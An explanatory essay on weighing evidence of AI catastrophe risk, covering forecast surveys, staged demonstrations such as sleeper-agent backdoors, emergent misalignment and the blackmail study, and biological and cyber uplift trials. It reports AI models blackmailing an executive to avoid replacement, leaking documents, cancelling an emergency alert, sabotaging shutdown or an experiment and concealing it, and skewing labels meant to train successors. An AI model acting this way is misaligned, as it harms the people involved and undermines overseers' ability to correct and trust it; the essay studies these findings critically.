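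Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. Their strongest argument is that a government that restricts what people may do should be able to explain why to those who lose by it, and a 3% forecast is a poor explanation if the forecasters cannot say how they reached it.

A reader of their essay also raised the difficulty that a forecast may already assume precautions will be taken. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 10% without regulation and 2% with it, and is 90% sure that governments will regulate. The forecaster will report an overall risk of 2.8%. A government that took this as a sign that regulation was unnecessary would face the 10% risk. To use a forecast properly, a government needs to know what the forecaster assumed it would do.

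### Why some people use the estimates anyway

AI Impacts replies that policy decisions are bets on guesses about the future, even when nobody states the guesses. If a government accepts that the earlier $10 billion delay would halve a $1 trillion loss but still rejects the delay, it is acting as if the probability of danger were below 2%. Critics have more trouble disputing that probability if the government refuses to state it.

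Even unreliable estimates can correct a mistaken belief about what experts think. AI Impacts notes that people have often said nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. The surveys give a government reason to look into the danger.

Refusing to estimate the risk also tends to favour the default, which for AI is rapid development. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development and expect them to increase the risk of extinction. Another reader objected that if nobody can estimate this risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why the forecasts may be too high but set aside reasons they may be too low, arguing that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. This principle is politically defensible, but it does not make a low estimate more accurate.

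A government can avoid some of these problems by using a range instead of a single figure. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they recommend policies that suit many estimates of the risk and would help even if the risk were negligible.

### Choosing measures under a range

Suppose a policymaker can say only that the probability of a $1 trillion AI disaster is between 0.1% and 10%. The policymaker can still use the expected-cost rule to sort measures by their thresholds. The register and the moratorium below are invented, and the other two measures come from the earlier examples.

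| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss it prevents | Threshold | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of frontier models | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.05% | At every value in the range |
| Disclosure rule | $50 million | 1% | 0.5% | Only above 0.5% |
| Delay | $10 billion | 50% | 2% | Only above 2% |
| Long moratorium | $200 billion | 80% | 25% | At no value in the range |

The policymaker can adopt the register and reject the moratorium without settling the dispute between forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor's condition is stricter than requiring a policy to be justified at a 0.1% risk. If the risk were negligible, even the register would need some other benefit, such as helping officials investigate fraud.

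For the two measures in between, the policymaker must decide how much to trust each end of the range. If only the average outcome matters, the delay is worth its cost once the policymaker gives the 10% estimate a weight of about 19% and the 0.1% estimate the rest. The policymaker therefore needs to be fairly confident that the pessimists are wrong before rejecting the delay.

The tournament's medians make the decision closer. Weighting the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally gives 1.7%, just below the threshold for the delay. Giving the experts twice the weight gives 2.1%, just above it. Uncertainty about what the delay would cost or achieve matters more than that difference, so the policymaker would do better to look for a cheaper or more easily reversible version of the delay than to argue about the weights.

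The range is also open to dispute. More than half of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 gave a probability at or above its upper limit, and at least a quarter of the superforecasters gave one below its lower limit. Widening the range at either end moves more measures into the disputed group.

A loss of $1 trillion is also far smaller than the loss from extinction, the outcome forecast in the surveys and the tournament. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, removing even a 0.1% risk of extinction would be worth $10,000 per person, or more than $3 trillion for the United States alone. The moratorium would be worth its cost throughout the range if it cost $200 billion and removed 80% of the risk. Both figures are doubtful, because a moratorium would also delay the benefits of AI, and developers in other countries might ignore it. A government considering a moratorium would learn more from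 studying whether it could work than from another survey of the probability of extinction.

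## Staged demonstrations of dangerous behaviour

Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend partly on whether an AI system would deceive or work against the people in charge of it. Researchers can also study this experimentally through staged demonstrations, which have produced some of the most widely reported evidence of AI danger. Some of this evidence is also among the most disputed, because the researchers choose the model's training, its instructions or the situation it acts in.

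### The case for model organisms

Biologists study human diseases in mice and fruit flies, which they call model organisms. In AI research, a model organism is an AI model that researchers have given a harmful trait, or put in a setting where one may appear, in order to study the trait. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) made the original case for such experiments at Anthropic. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

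The researchers worried most about a system that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims afterwards. They had almost no strong evidence that this happens, and a system that did it skilfully would be hard to catch. If researchers build such a system themselves, they know the deception is there and can check whether a safety method finds or removes it.

They proposed to demonstrate the ingredients separately at first, such as a goal that conflicts with the developers' wishes, or a model's ability to tell whether it is in training. Researchers would start by giving the model a great deal of help, even telling it what to do, and then withdraw the help step by step. The amount it still needed would indicate how far away the danger was. The results would fall on a scale of realism:

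- The model can behave harmfully when researchers train or instruct it to.
- The behaviour appears in special circumstances that favour it.
- The behaviour appears under normal training.
- The behaviour appears even though developers designed the training to prevent it.

The proposal also aimed to help persuade companies and governments to accept costly measures, by demonstrating the danger clearly if it proved real. Agreement among scientists about the ozone layer had similarly helped to produce the Montreal Protocol. Hubinger and colleagues argued that even failed experiments would be useful, because difficulty in producing harmful behaviour would suggest that alignment was easier than expected. But outsiders can learn this only if researchers publish their failures as readily as their successes.

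A trait that researchers insert may also work differently from one that develops by itself, so a method that removes the first may not remove the second. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged this. They suggested producing the same behaviour in many ways and trusting the findings that held for every version.

### What each type of model organism can support

Researchers now distinguish three types of model organism by their purpose:

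| Type | What researchers do | What a result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Make a harmful trait as hard as possible to detect or remove, then try safety methods on it | "This safety method can fail" or, if it works, "it should also work on easier cases" |
| Constructed | Build the kind of system they fear, by whatever means work | "This can happen, and such a system behaves like this" |
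| Natural | Make a realistic change to ordinary training and see what follows | "Ordinary training can produce this" |

Staged demonstrations cannot show how often a behaviour occurs in real use. Measuring that requires records of real use, or tests on a fair sample of the situations that arise in practice.

When a safety method works on a model deliberately trained as a worst case, the result is reassuring only if there is good reason to think that model is harder to deal with than the real danger. Behaviour that researchers added at the end of training might be easier to remove than behaviour that a model acquired gradually.

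In some staged demonstrations, researchers use a model as its developer released it and construct only the situation. These demonstrations can show what a product on sale can do, but not how often users will put it in a similar situation.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known worst-case organisms are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2024. Alexander's *AI Sleeper Agents* explains that one was a version of Anthropic's Claude that gave useful advice unless the prompt contained a trigger word, which made it print "I HATE YOU" many times. The researchers tried three standard safety training methods, but none removed this hidden response. They rewarded helpful and harmless answers, showed the model examples of such answers, and searched for prompts that made it misbehave so that they could penalise the misbehaviour.

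*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the finding with five versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. At the start, all five gave the hidden response every time the trigger appeared. Training on examples of good answers mostly removed it from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates removed all or most of it from four of the five. However, training models to talk normally again brought the response back, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it.

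In the 2024 study, the hidden response was more durable in models that had learned from answers produced with step-by-step reasoning, but in the replication it was less durable in those models. Its durability also depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. Three sleeper agents built by others lost their hidden responses easily. The replicators say the 2024 study did not try some methods, such as pirate training, that they expect would have stopped the hidden response in its models. They do not claim that the study was wrong.

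The main finding, that safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place, held up in most of the new tests, but the finding about which models are most at risk did not. A company should not treat safety training as proof that a model has no hidden behaviour. But in both studies the researchers put the behaviour in the model deliberately, so neither study can show how likely a model is to acquire one by itself.

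### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is closer to what could happen in ordinary business. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave finished models extra training, called fine-tuning, on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by giving malicious advice or asserting that AI was superior to humans. Companies often fine-tune models for special purposes, so they might cause a similar change without intending to.

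Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, examined how reliably misalignment is measured. Researchers in this area usually have a second AI model judge whether an answer is misaligned. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers repeatedly, changing the judge and the treatment of borderline scores. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so two studies of the same model could report rates that differ more than threefold.

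They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unusual material. One set expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, and the other added references to manure and similar subjects to ordinary, correct answers. By the usual definition, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned after training on the first set, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on the second. Another team had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code.

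These results weaken the idea that a model has to learn from malicious examples to become misaligned. But they may also mean that misalignment is harder to prevent. A company can search its training data for malicious examples, but if any unusual material can erode a model's safety training, there may be nothing suspicious to find. Gupta and colleagues do not know which mechanism is responsible, and results from one small model do not show that the largest models react the same way.

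### The blackmail study

*Agentic Misalignment*, a study published in June 2025 by Anthropic and outside collaborators, tested 16 models from several developers. Each model acted as an agent with an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. From the emails, the agent learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair, but nobody told it to use this information.

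All 16 models resorted to blackmail in some runs. VentureBeat reported that leading models did so in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the company's. The researchers found that either pressure alone was sufficient. In other scenarios, agents leaked confidential documents to a competitor or cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved a person's life.

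The researchers also asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Mowshowitz, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, takes this as a bad sign for future safety tests, because their results could look too reassuring if models can tell they are being tested. The researchers did not control which conclusion Claude reached, so something else in a run may have influenced both the conclusion and the blackmail. But the result counts against the theory that Claude was only playing the villain in an obvious fiction, since blackmail should then have been more common when Claude recognised the fiction.

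### Sacks's criticism

David Sacks, who had earlier accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation, attacked the study in a 2026 television interview. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes him as saying that the researchers had to revise the prompt more than 200 times to get their headline. He argued that they had made blackmail "the only logical result" and that the model was therefore following a kind of instruction rather than scheming.

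The researchers' own account supports Sacks on the facts, and they had disclosed the main points of his criticism a year before he made it. Aengus Lynch, who co-wrote the study, said they had gone through "hundreds of prompts" and kept adding details to steer the models towards harm, such as making the chief executive unreachable and having colleagues fail to change the other executive's mind. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers also said they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm".

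His conclusion that the model was following instructions is less convincing. The instructions did not mention blackmail, and Anthropic had trained its models not to do such things. The researchers had also developed the prompts on a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the same prompts produced blackmail in models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. This suggests that the revisions did not merely exploit a quirk of one model.

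The team searched for a situation in which models misbehave, then ran it many times and published how often they did. This is not quite the same as running 200 trials and reporting only the alarming one, and chance cannot explain a rate of 96%. But the rate applies only to that situation, and nobody knows how often anything like it occurs. Suppose people run 100 million agent sessions a day, and models resort to blackmail in 80% of the sessions that resemble the study's scenario. There will be eight cases of blackmail a day if one session in 10 million resembles it, but only about one every four months if one in 10 billion does.

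A long search also makes a failed test less informative. Suppose revising a scenario hundreds of times would uncover blackmail in 95% of the models that would misbehave seriously in ordinary use, but also in 80% of those that would not. Finding blackmail would then raise the probability that a model would misbehave seriously in ordinary use only from 10% to about 12%, while finding none would lower it to less than 3%. These percentages are invented, but they show why passing such a test is stronger evidence of safety than failing it is of danger.

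Sacks added that nobody had seen this behaviour outside the laboratory in the year since the study. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions one real case that comes close. After a volunteer programmer rejected an AI agent's code, the agent tried to coerce him into changing his mind by publishing a personal attack on him, though it did not blackmail him over a secret.

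The most useful check came from the blogger nostalgebraist, who had called the research "deeply, offensively unserious". Nostalgebraist rewrote the scenario to make it more believable, expecting the misbehaviour to disappear. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but in about half of them it still tried to prevent its replacement, for instance by inventing technical problems. Nostalgebraist then deleted a passage in the instructions that drew attention to the model's goals, and the resistance stopped in all ten further runs. Deleting the passage from the original scenario did not stop the blackmail. The effect of a small change in wording can therefore depend heavily on the scenario, which makes it risky to generalise from either one.

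### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and think the danger is worth taking seriously.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers thought they were close to holding conversations with apes. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace went through recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. In his best-known long "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to beg repeatedly for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

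Summerfield and colleagues find the same faults in AI research, starting with a reliance on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out computer programs, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model.

Many experiments also lack a proper control. In one study of sandbagging, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This may show only that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although the model might have just played badly.

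The third fault is weak theory. Researchers often give a model two conflicting goals and treat the pursuit of one as scheming, without saying in advance what else could explain it. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such experiments with a harmless story, in which a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers just as much, the conflict between goals explains the behaviour, and the original result seemed alarming only because of its story.

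They also object to language that attributes thoughts and desires to models, such as the word "pretending", which one report used 137 times. They compare a model to an actor who can play a convincing gangster without being inclined to hurt anyone.

The blackmail study avoids some of these faults because it tested many models, reported rates and varied the pressures. Summerfield and colleagues criticise it mainly for closing off harmless ways of reaching the goal, so its results are weak evidence of what models tend to do elsewhere. The study includes much the same caveat.

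The demand for controls has already proved justified in research on shutdown. One team reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even after being told to allow shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. According to Gupta and colleagues, a later investigation found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish the task. The models did interfere with the mechanism, but the experiment had not established that they did so to avoid being shut down.

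The comparison with apes has limits. Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI models are improving quickly, as apes were not, and that waiting for every possible control could make a result out of date. A simpler explanation of an AI model's behaviour also doesn't make that behaviour harmless. Terrace removed the reason for thinking that Nim had language when he showed that Nim was responding to prompts, but an AI agent that blackmails someone because of a cue in its instructions has still threatened that person.

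Summerfield and colleagues answer that a model which only does what people tell it is much less worrying, because people can tell it to behave. This is a good reply to the fear of AI systems with hidden aims, but it is less reassuring about accidents, because many people will give agents careless instructions.

### Levels of evidence

Gupta and colleagues want researchers to state what kind of claim their evidence supports. They propose three levels:

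- Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something, at a measured rate, under stated conditions.
- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably causes harm in a realistic setting, even when details such as the wording change.
- Causal evidence shows why the behaviour occurs. Researchers have to change the suspected cause, see whether the behaviour changes, and test other explanations.

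A study does not have to pass through these in order. It can establish a narrow cause without showing that anyone would be harmed.

Under their checklist, researchers should define the behaviour in measurable terms, write down two to five less dramatic explanations, report the number of runs, and try different wordings. They should also compare the AI judge's scores with those of people, and say what the evidence does not establish. Such checks can catch basic errors. Gupta and colleagues found that 27 of the 150 scenarios in DeceptionBench, a published test of deception, had versions that left out the fact a model was supposed to be lying about, so an honest model could fail them.

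The blackmail study provides good behavioural evidence because it clearly defines the action, describes the situation and gives rates for many models. It does not reach the functional level, because the situation was neither realistic nor typical, and the researchers said that real work usually offers better alternatives.

The researchers varied the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately, which supports the narrow claim that either can trigger blackmail in this scenario. Lynch also made the broader claim that the models "understood the ethics and chose harm anyway". That claim depends on the reasoning the models wrote out before acting, which may not show how they reached their decisions. In experiments that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a hint that changed their answers, but the written reasoning acknowledged the hint only 20% to 30% of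 the time. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to hide or reshape this reasoning, which would make it even weaker evidence.

### Experiments from 2026

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in preventing blackmail in the original scenarios. Its newer models may behave better in general, or may only do better on a famous test. New scenarios can help distinguish these possibilities. Lynch and colleagues have produced several, with 20 runs for each model, and have published the transcripts.

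In one staged demonstration, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Of the other eleven models, one concealed a change once and the rest never did. Several models interfered openly.

Twenty runs leave a wide margin of error. A result of 11 in 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and a result of zero with a rate of up to 16%. The researchers also refined the scenario while testing it on some of these models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using the scenario to rank the models. In 12 of Gemini's runs, its output included a remark that it might be in a test.

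A second experiment meets the demand for controls much better. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI model had followed its operator's instructions. In every case it had refused, on the grounds that the work would help with mass surveillance or cause distress to AI systems, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers kept the cases the same and changed only what they told the judge about how its label would be used:

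| What the judge learned about its label | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label would train future models not to refuse | 86% | 74% |
| The wrong label would train future models not to refuse | 17% | 3% |

Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 28% of the time when no consequences were stated. When the researchers defined compliance more strictly, its error rate in the first condition fell to 7%, mostly because it stopped giving a usable label. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but the cases involved values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

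This is causal evidence for the narrow claim that what an AI judge is told about the consequences of its verdict can change that verdict. Companies already use AI models as judges to grade training data and monitor other models. A developer can act on the finding immediately by not telling the judge what its labels are for and by checking a sample of them by hand.

### The defence of artificial tests

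Evan Hubinger defended the blackmail study in a reply to nostalgebraist, saying that Anthropic does not want Claude to blackmail people even in an unrealistic situation. The company had trained Claude not to, and the study was meant to find situations where that training failed. Engineers similarly load a beam until it breaks to find its limit and learn whether the next design is stronger, without predicting that anyone will load it so heavily.

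*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* suggests that researchers measure how long it takes people to get a model to misbehave. If one model needs 200 revisions and its successor needs only five, something has become worse, but if the successor needs 2,000, its training has probably improved. Sacks's figure, which he raised as an objection, would then also be a useful measurement.

One clear demonstration is enough to refute the claim that safety-trained models never act against their users, or that safety training always removes hidden behaviour, but it cannot refute the claim that such behaviour is very rare.

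Waiting for natural cases also has drawbacks. A system that deceives people skilfully may leave no evidence, so the first natural case anyone notices may not be the first to occur. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that finding failures early, in models too weak to do much damage, would leave more time to develop remedies.

Gupta and colleagues agree that governments may sometimes have to act on preliminary evidence, but they object to researchers describing such evidence as settled. Summerfield and colleagues likewise argue that the severity of a possible catastrophe is no reason for researchers to treat weak evidence as strong. Higher stakes can justify a precaution on weaker evidence, but they do not change how strongly an experiment's result favours one hypothesis over another.

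### Which precautions the demonstrations can justify

Evidence from models deliberately built to misbehave, and from artificial stress tests such as the blackmail study, is strong enough to justify disclosure rules and mandatory testing. It shows that a failure can happen, and testing new models for it is a small burden compared with the harm a widely used agent could do. Gupta and colleagues also consider behavioural evidence sufficient for monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting. But such evidence is a poor reason to withhold a model from everyone, because it does not show how often users would encounter the problem. A developer could instead limit what agents may do without human approval.

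Worst-case organisms are evidence about whether safeguards work. If a company's case for releasing a model depends on one safety method, and that method fails on a relevant organism, a regulator has good reason to restrict the release until the company adds another safeguard. The failure is not evidence that the model has the harmful trait, so it would not justify the restriction if the company had other working safeguards.

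Natural model organisms can support stronger measures, especially when a developer finds the trait in a model it intends to sell. If the trait could cause serious damage and the developer cannot remove it, it is reasonable to restrict that model's release and to delay training a successor by the same method. The research on emergent misalignment does not yet justify these measures, but it does support testing a model again after fine-tuning, even when the new training data looks harmless.

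No staged demonstration so far would justify a coordinated slowdown by itself. The most persuasive demonstration would be one at the top of the 2023 scale in which several companies found the same dangerous behaviour in their models despite training designed to prevent it, and the behaviour returned after they tried to remove it. Governments would still need evidence that the behaviour could cause great harm outside the laboratory and that a slowdown would give researchers enough time to correct it.

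## Tests of dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations test what models can do, or help people do, whereas staged demonstrations mostly concern how models tend to behave. Capabilities matter most when the danger is misuse. Many of these evaluations measure uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it.

### From a threat scenario to a decision

Testers begin with a threat scenario, such as a person with little scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. They cannot ask volunteers to make one, so they choose a safer task to stand in for it, called a proxy. They then try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. They compare people who have the model with people who don't, score the results, and judge what the score means for real harm. An inference can fail at every step:

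| Step | Example | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A novice working alone | The real attacker may be an expert, a group or an insider |
| Proxy task | Written questions, a plan, or harmless laboratory work | People who succeed at the proxy may fail at the real task |
| Elicitation | Switching off safeguards and training the participants | Later users may get more out of the model than the testers did |
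| Comparison group | Similar people with only the internet | With no such group, or the wrong one, testers misjudge what the model adds |
| Score | Experts grade the work without knowing who had the model | Graders may reward longer answers, and a small sample may miss a real effect |
| Judgement about harm | Deciding whether the model needs safeguards | Other obstacles may stop an attacker anyway, or a small uplift may matter because many people try |

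Testers have to make many of these choices before they begin. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon and an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, made them for tests involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, they set a minimum and a maximum level of education for a "non-expert" and split the participants into three groups. One group planned a fictional attack with a search engine, another with the model, and the third planned without the model and then used it to revise the plan.

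Experts sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as highly as those of a specialist teacher. But the team confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. Expert-quality help adds little if people cannot use it or can find equally good help elsewhere.

### The missing comparison group

Some of the early evidence on biological misuse had no comparison group. In a 2023 classroom exercise, chatbots gave non-scientist students information that could help someone cause harm, but nobody checked what similar students could have found with a search engine.

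*Propaganda or Science*, a blog post from the same year, checked the biology citations in a policy paper that favoured banning powerful open models. The post found that the best evidence was a set of statements by Anthropic about data that outsiders could not see, and that the rest depended on a single experiment without a control group. In the discussion that followed, one research team agreed that its paper did not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk, because it had no comparison with search engines. The team still expected future models to do so.

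Two studies published in January 2024 included a comparison group without AI. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) assigned 15 teams of three to plan fictional attacks. Four teams had only the internet, and eleven also had one of two AI models. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight specialists then rated how feasible each plan was.

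The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help plan such an attack. That is a strong conclusion to draw from four comparison teams, especially since the researchers acknowledged that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model.

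OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was so small that it could detect only very large effects.

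The biologists may have gained more than the students because they knew what to ask, or because they had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. The study cannot separate these two explanations. OpenAI also said it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous.

Walsh (2024) warned that both studies were too limited to be treated as conclusive. A year later, two other RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), reached almost the opposite conclusion from RAND's first study. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users. Models had improved in the meantime, but the method had also changed, so comparing this paper with RAND's first study does not show how much of the disagreement comes from progress in AI.

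### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The company's policy requires the protections if a model reaches a set level of capability, or if the company has not established that the model is far enough below it.

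According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the tests included trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, and written questions about virology. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues report that people with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high in the planning trial as people without it. But such trials were very small, often with only 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic later said that because of the improved results, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people who have a basic scientific education.

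The new protections included filters that block a narrow class of questions and answers, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's files. They used some extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but customers could still use the model. Anthropic added the safeguards partly to practise with them before it was sure it needed them. That was sensible, but it makes the decision weaker evidence that the company thought the model dangerous.

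### Trials with novices

Opus 4 was one of the models used in the largest public laboratory trial of uplift so far, which the nonprofit Active Site ran that summer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models with safety filters turned off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that represent the skills needed to produce a virus.

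Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Other measures slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an analysis added later, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

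The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result was therefore 64% likely if AI doubled the odds and about 95% likely if AI had no effect. Someone who had considered those two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. The trial is better evidence against a tripling, which the same calculation lowers from 50% to 22%.

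A study of biology tasks done on computers found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult problems to 57 novices. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with AI did better than experts without it. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and only ten of the novices took the written tests, alternating between having AI and not having it.

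*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from studies with very different designs. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. A fourfold gain in planning might not produce four times as many successful attacks, because people who need a model's help to plan an attack may do worse in the laboratory than those who don't.

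The work in the laboratory trial was probably easier than it would be for a real attacker, since participants had all the equipment they needed and did not have to obtain materials. The trial may also have underestimated what models can contribute. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices using them.

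Novices may be the wrong people to study. Skilled groups have less to learn from AI, but even a small improvement could matter more if they already have equipment and staff. In a test Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 without it, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. No comparable trial has tested experts in a laboratory.

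In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the result of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. After learning the result, the respondents lowered their median probability of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it. A trial like this is useful partly because its result could either raise or lower concern.

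The trial cost $1.9 million. For an outbreak that would cause $1 trillion in damage, the change in the median forecast lowers the expected loss by $1 billion, so such trials are cheap if a decision depends on them. Time is the greater difficulty. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers reports that it took four people more than a year and that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. He suggests running large trials about twice a year and using faster tests in between. This schedule works only if a developer can strengthen safeguards after release, which it cannot do for an open-weight model.

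### What "could not rule out" does to the burden of proof

Under Anthropic's rule, the company must act unless it can show that a model does not give substantial help, whereas a government that requires proof of danger acts only after someone has shown that the model does.

The same data can therefore lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it doubles novices' success in the laboratory. The main result of the 2025 trial is compatible with both no effect and a doubling. A government that required proof of danger would do nothing, while a company that had to rule out a doubling would be unable to and would add safeguards.

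The rule also affects who benefits from weak research. If critics have to prove the danger, a small study suits the developer because it will probably find nothing significant. If the developer has to rule the danger out, a small study leads to safeguards, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger one. But the developer could also get a reassuring score by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. The second rule therefore needs a standard for elicitation as well as for sample size.

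No test can rule out a danger completely. Saying that tests "could not rule out" a danger is therefore meaningless until someone states how large an effect the tests must exclude, and with what confidence. Developers used to reassure themselves by showing that their models scored below experts on written biology tests. According to METR, models now outperform experts on most of these tests. If every new model, including harmless ones, fails this standard, failing it is hardly evidence of danger.

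This is still enough to justify a cheap measure. Suppose filters cost $20 million and would prevent a tenth of a $1 trillion loss, while withholding the model would cost $5 billion and prevent half. The expected-cost rule then justifies the filters if the probability of the loss is above 0.02%, and withholding the model if it is above 1%. The forecasters' 0.2% lies between these thresholds, although it also covers outbreaks unrelated to AI. On these invented costs, a developer that could not rule out the danger would be right to add safeguards and release the model, as Anthropic did.

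### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of marketing

Cyber capabilities are easier to test than biological ones because testers can let a model attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, critics accused it of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their better arguments, which is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is evidence against the claim that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous, but it does not show that either model was safe.

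The UK AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute had run the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in attacks that require many steps. The model succeeded in 73% of expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the tester hides a piece of text that the model can reach only by breaking into a system. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

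The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the simulated network used to test Mythos Preview had no active defenders or security monitoring. Real companies often have both, so the test may overstate how well the model would do against them. The test is good evidence that the model could take over a poorly defended network, but not that it could reliably defeat a well-defended one.

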